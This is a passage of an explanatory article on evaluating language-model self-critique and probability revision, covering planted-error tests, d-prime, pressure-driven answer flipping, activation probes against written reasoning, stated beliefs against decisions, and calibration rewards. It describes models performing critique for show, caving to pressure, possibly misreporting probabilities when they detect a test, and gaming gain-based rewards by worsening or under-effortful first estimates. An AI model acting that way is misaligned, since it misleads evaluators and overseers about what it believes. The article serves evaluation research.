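*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives more favourable evidence for critique. Adding an explicit critique stage raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of contest problems and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. The researchers conclude that the critique did more than add text. A placebo of the same length would test that conclusion directly.

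### Planting an error

A tester who plants an error in a model's reasoning knows what the critique should find. In an invented example, the reasoning says that 3 of the last 20 similar bills passed, and the model gives a new bill a 30% chance of passing. The tester changes the 3 to 13, and the probability rises to 50%. If the model then criticises the altered reasoning and lowers its probability to 35%, it has reversed 15 of the 20 percentage points the error added. The tester should also pair the altered reasoning with a placebo critique, to see how much the probability would have fallen anyway.

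The tester can then sort the critiques by whether they mention the error. If a critique doesn't mention it, the model has failed to find it. If a critique identifies the error but the probability stays at 50%, the model has found the error without using it, which is strong evidence of a performed critique. This test works only if the planted error affects p0, because otherwise the revision has no effect to reverse.

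*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* includes a simple version of this test. Models had to identify which of two numbers was even, and in some prompts the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. Its revisions therefore depended on the question as well as on the answer it was shown.

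A model may catch planted errors more easily than its own. Tsui's results suggest that models correct errors more readily when someone else appears to have made them. A model that passes this test can respond to a fault it finds, but it may still miss faults in its normal reasoning.

### Valid and invalid critiques

A model should revise when a critique points out a real fault, and hold firm when the fault is imaginary. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, measures this with two rates. The hit rate is the share of valid critiques after which the model revises. The false-alarm rate is the share of invalid critiques after which it revises. The measure that combines them is called d-prime:

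d-prime = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, −0.52 for 30% and 1.28 for 90%. A model that revises after 70% of valid critiques and 30% of invalid ones has a d-prime of about 1.05. A model that revises after 90% of both has a d-prime of 0. The second model revises after more valid critiques than the first, but only because it revises after nearly all critiques.

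A second measure, the criterion, shows this general tendency. It is the average of the two Z values with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the first model and −1.28 for the second. A negative value means the model leans towards revising.

To apply d-prime to probabilities, the tester has to decide what counts as a revision, such as a move of at least ten percentage points in the direction the critique supports. The AUROC avoids this choice by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen valid critique moves the probability further in that direction than a randomly chosen invalid one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a d-prime of 1.05 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77.

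### An experiment with 969 questions

*Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (Barnes, 2026) measured d-prime for four Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models, using 969 questions about science and common sense and critiques from an existing collection. A model received a valid critique explaining its error when its answer was wrong, and a critique wrongly claiming an error when its answer was right.

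| Model | First answers right | Revised after valid critique | Revised after invalid critique | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47.3% | 99.3% | 82.0% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59.0% | 98.6% | 87.3% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 68.5% | 95.6% | 52.1% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.2% | 92.4% | 36.1% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.5% | 93.3% | 37.5% | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.2% | 63.7% | 9.9% | 1.64 |

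All six models distinguished valid critiques from invalid ones to some extent, but models with similar d-primes behaved very differently. The smallest Qwen model accepted almost every critique, while the larger Gemma model rejected more than a third of the valid ones. A high d-prime can also depend on very few answers when a rate is close to 100%. If the smallest model had revised after 98% of valid critiques instead of 99.3%, its d-prime would have been 1.14.

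The largest Qwen model switched away from a right answer after 22% of invalid critiques when its initial confidence was above the median, and after 51% when it was below. In the smallest model, initial confidence made almost no difference.

A weakness of the design is that valid critiques always accompanied wrong answers and invalid ones always accompanied right answers. A model could get a positive d-prime whatever the critique says, by revising its wrong answers more often because it is less sure of them, as can happen when a tester simply asks again.

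Part of Barnes's work suggests that the critiques' content mattered. For the same model and questions, d-prime was about 0.3 with template critiques, which used the same reasoning every time and changed only the letter of the answer, and 1.2 with critiques specific to the question. A stricter test would give each answer both a valid and an invalid critique in separate calls.

These critiques came from outside the model, so the results show how models judge criticism but not whether they can produce good criticism. Barnes also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

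### Giving way to pressure

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) questioned the answers of ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without giving any argument against them. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The researchers called this the FlipFlop effect.

Models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?", which adds an opinion but no reason. In a before-and-after test, a critique prompt that implies the answer is wrong could similarly increase revisions.

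The experiment also shows how large a d-prime the model's own uncertainty can produce. When challenged, GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, although none of the challenges criticized its reasoning. Counting the challenges to wrong answers as valid critiques and those to right answers as invalid would give a d-prime of 0.74. Barnes's figures need a baseline of this kind.

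These models are old, and current ones may respond differently. But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* found a more specific problem in the later Gemma 3 12B. The researchers told Gemma what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, though no such model existed. They then compared the change in Gemma's confidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires.

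If Gemma gives its answer a 70% probability and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so Gemma should lower its probability to 50%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

Gemma responded even to advice that was no better than a coin toss. When a model that is right 50% of the time on two-option questions disagreed with it, Gemma switched answers more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because Gemma was not shown its earlier answer.

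The researchers treat this overreaction to contradiction as separate from the models' overconfidence in answers they can see are their own. General sycophancy would make the models overweight agreement too, which Gemma hardly did. Self-critique combines the two tendencies, because the model reads its own reasoning together with objections to it. A small average revision could therefore result from two large errors in opposite directions.

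A model's response to a text also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The tester should therefore attribute the real critique, the placebo and the borrowed critique to the same author. To measure the effect of the author, the tester can keep the text the same and change only its attribution. *BASIL* (2025) does this with opinions, presenting a view first in the abstract, then as a third party's and then as the user's.

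### Separating argument from pressure

A critique can contain a sound argument and also put pressure on the model. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two by varying each independently. Each of its 36 scenarios has four versions, with or without relevant evidence and with or without someone pressing for a conclusion. In one scenario, the model has to judge whether a patient should receive antibiotics.

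The same design works for critiques. In this invented example, the model first gives the claim a probability of 60%, and each critique suggests that this is too high.

| | No real fault | Real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 60% | 45% |
| Insistent tone | 52% | 41% |

The fault lowers the probability by 15 points when the tone is neutral and by 11 when it is insistent, an average of 13. The insistent tone lowers it by 8 points without a fault and by 4 with one, an average of 6. A tester who compared only the first probability with the one after an insistent critique of a real fault would have attributed the entire 19-point drop to the fault.

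Guo and Cui found that their comparisons between small Qwen and Llama models could change with the control text or response format. In some settings, telling a model to resist pressure made it move in the direction opposite to the pressure, which is no more justified than giving in.

Barnes tested what happens when a critique's argument conflicts with social pressure. After each critique, Barnes told the model that a panel of reviewers had voted five to two for the wrong response, either keeping the answer after a valid critique or changing it after an invalid one. The d-prime of the largest Qwen3.5 model fell from 1.53 to −0.10, so it no longer distinguished valid critiques from invalid ones. With a four-to-three vote, its d-prime was 0.63. The larger Gemma model, which had seemed resistant to revision in the main experiment, still had a d-prime of 0.60 with the five-to-two vote.

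### Revising on outside evidence

Models may also revise badly when they receive real news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) introduce EvolveCast, a test built from 1,613 pairs, each matching one of 203 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with a news item. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave one forecast from the question alone and another after reading a related headline. The researchers compared each change with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

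The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed still when the crowd's did, only 22% to 35% of the time. The researchers describe the revisions as inconsistent and usually too small. When they asked one Llama-based model only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, its agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to nearly 49%. Part of the difficulty was therefore turning a judgment about direction into a number.

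EvolveCast has no placebo headline, and the second prompt also gives a later date. Some of the change in probability could therefore come from the date alone.

*The Corroboration Illusion* includes both a placebo and known outcomes. It tested small models on 500 resolved questions and found that ordinary news articles made their forecasts worse. (Its main subject is false articles, which did much more damage.)

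| Model | Without news | With news | With news and five placebo articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.252 |

The placebo articles were invented reports that gave equal weight to both outcomes. They raised the probabilities by about 3 or 4 points on average, when they should have had little effect, and worsened both Brier scores.

The news contained useful information, since Qwen's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.722. But its average forecast also rose, from 33% to 49%, and only 15% of the events happened. This general rise accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 increase in its Brier score. The models seem to have treated coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen, much as a model might treat the presence of a critique as a sign that its answer is wrong.

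Larger models can also overreact. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several others on 4,975 reasoning problems. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the probabilities and found an average slope of 1.16, where a slope of 1 corresponds to Bayes' theorem. At that slope, evidence that should raise the probability of a yes-or-no claim from 60% to 75% would raise it to about 78%.

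Prompts with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores, from 0.18 with ordinary prompting to 0.25 when the model received retrieved information. This is only a correlation, and the slope depends on how the researchers converted each piece of evidence into a number, so this result can't establish how much these models overreact in general.

### Whether a human crowd is a fair standard

Yuan and colleagues compare models with the crowd because an outcome is a poor guide to what a forecaster should have believed earlier. If an event is 60% likely given the news, 60% is the right forecast, but a model that forecasts 100% gets a better score when the event happens.

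This is a problem for a single question but not for the average over many, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The advantage of using the crowd is instead that it reduces the role of luck. If the crowd's probability is the best available, a forecast's expected Brier score is its squared distance from that probability plus an amount that no forecaster can change. Scoring against the crowd then favours the same forecasts as scoring against outcomes, but needs fewer questions.

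The comparison becomes unfair when the model's probabilities are more accurate than the crowd's. Suppose the crowd gives each claim in a group a probability of 50%, and a model revises its own probabilities from 50% to 80%. If 80% of the claims are true, the model's expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, but the model looks worse in the comparison because it has moved away from the crowd.

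For the small models above, the crowd is a reasonable standard. On the questions in *The Corroboration Illusion*, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, less than half that of the best model. The betting market in *Forecast-Dojo* also beat the average model. A tester with a stronger model should first check whether the crowd still forecasts better on resolved questions.

EvolveCast also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The crowd's forecast reflects everything its members have learned since the question opened, while the model sees one headline in the main test. And the researchers rescale the crowd's forecast with a formula that turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%, so a model that matched the original forecast exactly would appear overconfident.

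For claims with no outcome yet, a tester can check whether p1 is closer than p0 to the crowd's current forecast, provided that the model has not seen that forecast. The tester should make the same comparison after the placebo, since a critique that only makes the model more cautious could also bring it closer to the crowd. The crowd's own revisions are not a suitable standard, because the crowd has no reason to change its forecast in the few minutes between p0 and p1, and any revision by the model would therefore count as a mistake.

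## Whether the stated probability is what the model believes

A before-and-after test scores what a model reports. A model that writes a critique for show could also report a lower number for show, since in ordinary writing a list of faults usually leads to a more cautious estimate. There are two ways to look behind the number. Researchers with access to a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, can check whether these change when the number does. Anyone else can give the model decisions that depend on the claim and check whether its choices change. (Here, a model's "belief" means only the probability that best predicts what it does.)

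### Finding the answer before the text gives it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues tried to detect a model's answer before its written reasoning stated it. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from the much harder GPQA.

The researchers used three methods at each point in the reasoning. A probe predicted the model's final choice from its activations up to that point. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose at once. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

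The researchers then measured the gap between how much each method improved as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means that more text helped both methods equally. A large gap usually means that the probe or forced answer was right early on and the monitor improved later.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
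| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 seems to work out its answers to hard questions as it writes, but to have many of its answers to easy questions from the start. GPT-OSS fits this account less well, because its gap on the hard questions was about half its gap on the easy ones. Part of the gap may come from how the monitor was instructed, which was to reply "N/A" whenever the text gave no clear sign.

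### Turning points in the text

The monitor also marked turning points, which are passages with backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation. The detailed results support a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The researchers called a response highly confident if the probe gave the same answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this standard. They had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 for the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points were about twice as common in the less confident responses, but they still occurred in the highly confident ones. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that about 15% of its turning points were in highly confident responses.

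Not all of the less confident responses contained a large shift. A response would fall in that group even if the probe stayed at 85% throughout. The questions in that group were probably also harder, so a model that had only learned to write "wait" on hard questions could produce the same difference.

The timing evidence is inconclusive. R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. If critique changes beliefs, the shift should come after the model reconsiders, and R1 showed little or no sign of that. The results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent, and all the timing results depended heavily on the size of shift and the number of steps that the researchers chose.

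Individual responses can differ widely. On a question about the term "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe stayed above 90% for the same answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2. After R1 wrote that the two versions differ, both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

### What the probe measures

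The researchers trained the probe on the model's final answers, so it predicts which answer the model will end with. If it assigns 90% to option B, about nine in ten such responses should end with B. This isn't the probability that B is true, and it doesn't show that the model would choose B if it had to answer immediately. Similarly, a teacher might correctly predict a pupil's answer before the pupil has done the calculation.

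Forced answering partly fills this gap, because the model itself has to choose. As another check, the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU with 68% less text, so the remaining reasoning added little on those questions. But *Reasoning Theater* does not show that this holds in general. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model would give if stopped usually became stably correct only near the end of its reasoning.

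A probe may also detect the option the text is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in a logic puzzle. One probe identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

This may not undermine *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested a different model on MMLU, using a probe that took in all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change made the difference. For self-critique, it is safest to apply the probe after the critique has ended, because critiques often name alternative answers.

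### One number against sixteen responses

Most testers can't read the activations of commercial models, but they can compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 requests about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would give the higher result. Three requests were for a probability, and 13 were for a decision.

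Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

Here P is the probability that the model says yes, and b must be positive, so a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. They then estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time.

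For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of z estimated from all the other responses. For example, if z ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87% correctly, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5%, because chance is 50%. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries.

This result supports using stated probabilities, but it compares different cases. A model can rank a healthy patient below a sick one in both its stated probabilities and its decisions, even if a ten-point revision for one patient would not change what it does.

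In a smaller experiment that comes closer to this question, researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for probabilities after each one. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. What a model has just written can therefore shift its probabilities and decisions together, although nobody has tested this with critiques.

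### Choices that reveal more than the number

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions contained information about who was ill that the stated 30% left out.

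They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, and found that the stated probability was missing some information in every combination of model and task. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. For DeepSeek-R1, the reduction was 22% on heart disease but close to zero or negative on the other three tasks.

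A stated probability can omit information that affects the model's decision without the model hiding anything. If the model rounds both 28% and 32% to 30% but acts only when its unrounded estimate is above 30%, its decision shows whether the estimate was above 30%. The model also received each request in a separate call, so it may have reasoned differently before deciding than before giving the number.

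The researchers also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on childhood fever. The other six results were compatible with no change at some levels of probability.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger conflicts in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, a model gave a probability of diabetes after seeing part of a patient's record, and another after seeing the rest. The researchers also asked it how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been, given these answers and the first probability.

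The abstract reports average differences of up to 30% from this calculated update. The mean squared differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.25. If both figures are right, the worst model often nearly matched the calculated update and otherwise missed it by a wide margin. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability also predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, despite the extra information.

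But the "correct" update depends on how accurate the model's other answers are. A model might estimate the probability of diabetes well but be far off on how often people with diabetes have a particular glucose reading. The researchers used token probabilities because the models often refused to state a number, so the result may not apply to stated probabilities.

In another experiment, the models gave probabilities for 366 open questions from Metaculus and then bet on the same questions. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market had the wrong odds, so inability to bet doesn't explain the mismatch for these stronger models.

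The betting prompt may explain part of it. It showed the market's probability, which the models had not seen when they gave their own, and told them to form an estimate before betting. If seeing the market's probability pulled that estimate close to it, a small variation in the estimate could change which side the model bet on. The published prompt also gives a worked example of a bet on "Yes" but none on "No", whereas the coin-toss prompt gives one of each. That could have pushed the models towards "Yes" regardless of the probability they had stated earlier.

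### Why the results differ

| Study | Strongest model | Type of decision | Agreement with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | Mostly a stated threshold, error cost or bet | Number gives over 90% of predictive performance |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Diagnose or defer | Decision reduces prediction error by about 5% more |
| Pal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bet against a visible market price | Same side at most 79% of the time |

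Model strength explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder gave every model the same requests, and the weaker models' stated probabilities still predicted their choices less well. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent medical decision, an inconsistency the strongest model largely avoided.

Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 did badly on heart disease and well on the other medical tasks. The studies also set standards of different difficulty. A model can easily rank a patient it puts at 5% below one it puts at 60%, but to bet on the side its own estimate favors when the market is at 45% and that estimate is 47%, it needs a belief that stays steady to within two points.

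In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use invented data with known correct answers to separate mistakes in the probability from mistakes in acting on it. On the simplest problems, neither kind of mistake caused any loss for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. On harder problems, most of the loss for such models came from wrong probabilities.

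GPT-5.5 without reasoning often made poor decisions even on simple problems. When the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the action that the probability implied only 87% to 90% of the time. Some conflicts between the model's stated probabilities and its choices are therefore failures to work out the better option.

The evidence suggests that a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its choices when the model can reason and the decision rule is clear. For a small model, or one with reasoning switched off, a tester should check whether the stated probability predicts the model's choices before relying on it.

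### Numbers and choices can agree and both be wrong

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran asked eight models for an answer and a confidence level, and later had them decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". On average, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting whether the answer was right.

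For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance would (median AUROC 0.49).

There is also causal evidence that confidence affects choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered questions. When they made the activations more like those on high-confidence questions, the model declined fewer questions, and the opposite change made it decline more.

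A critique could therefore make a model less ready to commit to any answer, lowering both its stated probability and its willingness to bet. The two would agree even though the revision was unrelated to whether the claim was true. The model's betting choices, like its probabilities, need to be scored against outcomes.

### Adding decisions before and after the critique

A tester can add decisions to the prompt sequence given earlier, using the same saved reasoning and critique:

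1. Give the model the claim and its reasoning, and ask: "Act on this claim only if the probability that it is true is at least 10%. Do you act? Reply yes or no."
2. Repeat this in separate calls for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
3. Add the critique to the context and ask the same nine questions again.
4. Ask them once more with the placebo critique instead.

None of these calls should include p0 or p1. If the answers are yes up to 60% and no from 70%, they imply a probability of about 65%. If they switch back and forth, the tester can estimate the probability as ten times the number of yeses, plus five. Ten-point steps will miss small revisions, so a tester who expects these should use closer thresholds.

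The Brier score applies to choices as well. Suppose that at threshold t, acting on a false claim costs t and failing to act on a true one costs 1 − t. Acting then has the lower expected cost whenever the model's probability is above t. A model with probability p therefore acts at every threshold below p. Adding up the costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

- if the claim is false, the integral of t from 0 to p, which is p²/2
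- if the claim is true, the integral of 1 − t from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2

The Brier score is twice the total, so the tester can calculate a score gain from the choices and compare it with the gain from the stated probabilities.

In the *Saturday Night Live* example, the agent lowered its stated probability from 0.68 to 0.40, for a gain of 0.30. If its choices imply a probability of 0.65 both before and after the critique, the gain from its choices is zero. The revision then helps someone who reads the agent's forecasts but not someone who lets the agent place bets.

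A question that states a threshold is easy to follow but close to asking for the probability again, so a bet is a more independent check. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a way to build equivalent decisions from one threshold, by setting a certain payment of 100 against an uncertain payment of 100 divided by the threshold. For a threshold of 60%, the tester can offer the model a ticket that costs 100 and returns about 167 if the claim is true. The tester should state in the prompt that the price was chosen at random, so that the model doesn't treat it as evidence. If the model's choices change with the threshold wording but not with the bet, the tester can try both on claims with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, to see whether the model understands the bet.

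Yamin and colleagues point out that a model may be deliberately misreporting its probabilities even when its decisions are consistent with them. A model that detected that the decisions were part of a test could make them match the probabilities it had stated. This would be harder, but still possible, if the decisions looked like part of an ordinary task.

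## Using the scores to train models and forecasting agents

Developers can also use revision scores to train a model. It is safer to reward accurate probabilities than to reward the score gain, because a model can raise its gain by making its first probability worse. They can still use the gain to measure how much self-critique helped.

### Why rewarding improvement is unsafe

Suppose a model's actual probability for a claim is 80%, and its critique will not change that. If it reports 80% both times, its gain is zero. If it first reports 0% and then 80%, its expected Brier score falls from 0.80 to 0.16, an expected gain of 0.64, although the critique contributed nothing.

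A model gets its lowest expected Brier score by reporting its actual probability, but rewarding the gain favors a high (worse) first score. By the formula in the earlier proof, a model that reports r when its actual first probability is q adds (r − q)² to its expected gain. The first report that maximizes the expected gain is therefore 0% or 100%, whichever is further from q.

Real reconsideration produces a much smaller gain than starting with poor probabilities and then correcting them. The model in Case 1 started at 60%, sorted its claims into 80% and 40%, and gained 0.04. If it had first reported 0% for every claim and then gave the same revised probabilities, it would have gained 0.40.

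A model can also inflate its gain without misreporting anything, by putting less effort into its first estimate. Suppose the same model could have reached 80% and 40% before its first report. If it instead thinks only enough to reach an honest estimate of 60%, and does the rest of its thinking during the critique, it gains 0.04 instead of zero. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, but the final ones are no better than if the model had done all its thinking first. A proper scoring rule doesn't reveal this, because it rewards honest reports of whatever the model has worked out so far.

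Reinforcement learning can produce either strategy without the model planning it. The model generates many responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If poor first estimates happen to earn larger gains, they will become more common.

### Scoring each probability separately

A safer reward penalises both errors:

reward = −(p0 − y)² − (p1 − y)²

In the 80% example, the expected penalty is 0.32 if the model honestly reports 80% both times and 0.96 if it reports 0% first and then 80%. The penalty also rewards reasoning before the first report, because this improves the first score.

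Adding a bonus for improvement to this reward achieves little. If the bonus is c times the gain, the reward becomes:

−(1 − c)(p0 − y)² − (1 + c)(p1 − y)²

The bonus only shifts weight from the first probability to the revised one. When c reaches 1, the first probability no longer affects the reward, and above 1, a worse first probability again increases the reward.

Scoring the first and revised probabilities separately doesn't fully prevent the model from withholding effort on the first. For example, if the developer also penalises long responses, the model may still save its thinking for the critique. To check for this, the developer can compare the Brier scores of the first probabilities before and after training. If the gain from revision has grown because those scores got worse, the model has not become better at self-critique.

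It also helps to collect p0 in a call that doesn't mention the later critique, so that the model can't adjust its first estimate in anticipation. But if training rewards the first call for the later gain in score, it will still favour poor first estimates, so the reward for that call should depend only on the score of p0.

Developers should never reward a model simply for changing its probabilities. The model could earn that reward by moving every probability 20 points in a random direction, which worsens the average Brier score by 0.04. A penalty for changes would teach the model to keep its initial probability whatever faults it found. Even with separate scores, the model may learn to improve p1 by lowering every probability, so developers still need to run the control conditions after training.

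### RLCR: a reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't penalise guessing, and Damani and colleagues report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that it worsens calibration. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state its confidence after reasoning and subtracts the Brier score of that confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

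reward = c − (p − c)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that gives an answer with probability q of being right, and reports q as its confidence, scores q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its actual confidence in it.

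The logarithmic score would not work as well here. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, which is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the Brier score's advantage to its limited range. (A before-and-after test on a fixed claim avoids the problem, because the model can't choose a claim that is easy to score well on.)

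In tests on several datasets, RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. It also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards.

### CALIBER: one probability before reasoning and one after

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, builds on RLCR by asking for two probabilities in a single response: the chance of solving the problem, before reasoning, and the chance that the answer is right, afterwards. In training, the model attempts each problem 32 times, and the reward for one attempt is:

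reward = c + f + [1 − (u − s)²] + [1 − (v − c)²]

As before, c shows whether the answer is right. The format term, f, is 1 if the response has the required layout, and the other terms count only if it does. The probability before reasoning is u, and training compares it with s, the share of the 32 attempts that were right. The probability after reasoning is v, and training compares it with whether the actual answer is right.

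Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts are right, so s is 0.625. An attempt with a first probability u of 0.80 and a revised probability v of 0.90 gets a reward of 3.96 if its answer is right and 2.16 if it is wrong. No term rewards the difference between u and v, so the model can't gain by making its first probability worse.

Training on all the terms from the start caused a different problem. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's total reward with the totals of other attempts at the same problem. All 32 attempts share the same s, so if their values of u are similar, their rewards for u are almost equal and give the model little to learn from. The rewards for correctness vary much more, so they account for most of the differences between totals. As a result, the model's first probabilities collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

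Finlay and colleagues solved this with a warm-up stage that rewarded the model only for u and the format. This stage lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps for a 30-billion-parameter one. The remaining steps used the full reward.

The training set contained 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows how well the final probability performed on 1,000 other problems of the same kind.

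| Training | 7B calibration error | 7B Brier score | 30B calibration error | 30B Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| Correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.029 | 0.110 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.022 | 0.115 |

On the 7B model, CALIBER's calibration error was 52.5% lower than the best single-probability method's. On the 30B model, RLCR had a better Brier score than CALIBER. CALIBER's accuracy was lower than the correctness reward's, by 0.9 points on the 7B model and 1.6 points on the 30B model.

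These results may slightly overstate how well all the trained models perform, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose the best saved version of each. They made no further selection for the other datasets, where CALIBER also did well. On GPQA, the 30B model's calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best alternative.

### Swapping the two targets

To test whether each probability needs its own target, the researchers trained another version with the targets exchanged, comparing u with the correctness of the single answer and v with the success rate over all attempts. The table shows the Brier scores of the final probability.

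| Dataset | 7B, swapped | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-type mathematics | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| GPQA | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| TriviaQA | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.170 |
| SimpleQA | 0.354 | 0.163 | 0.356 | 0.214 |

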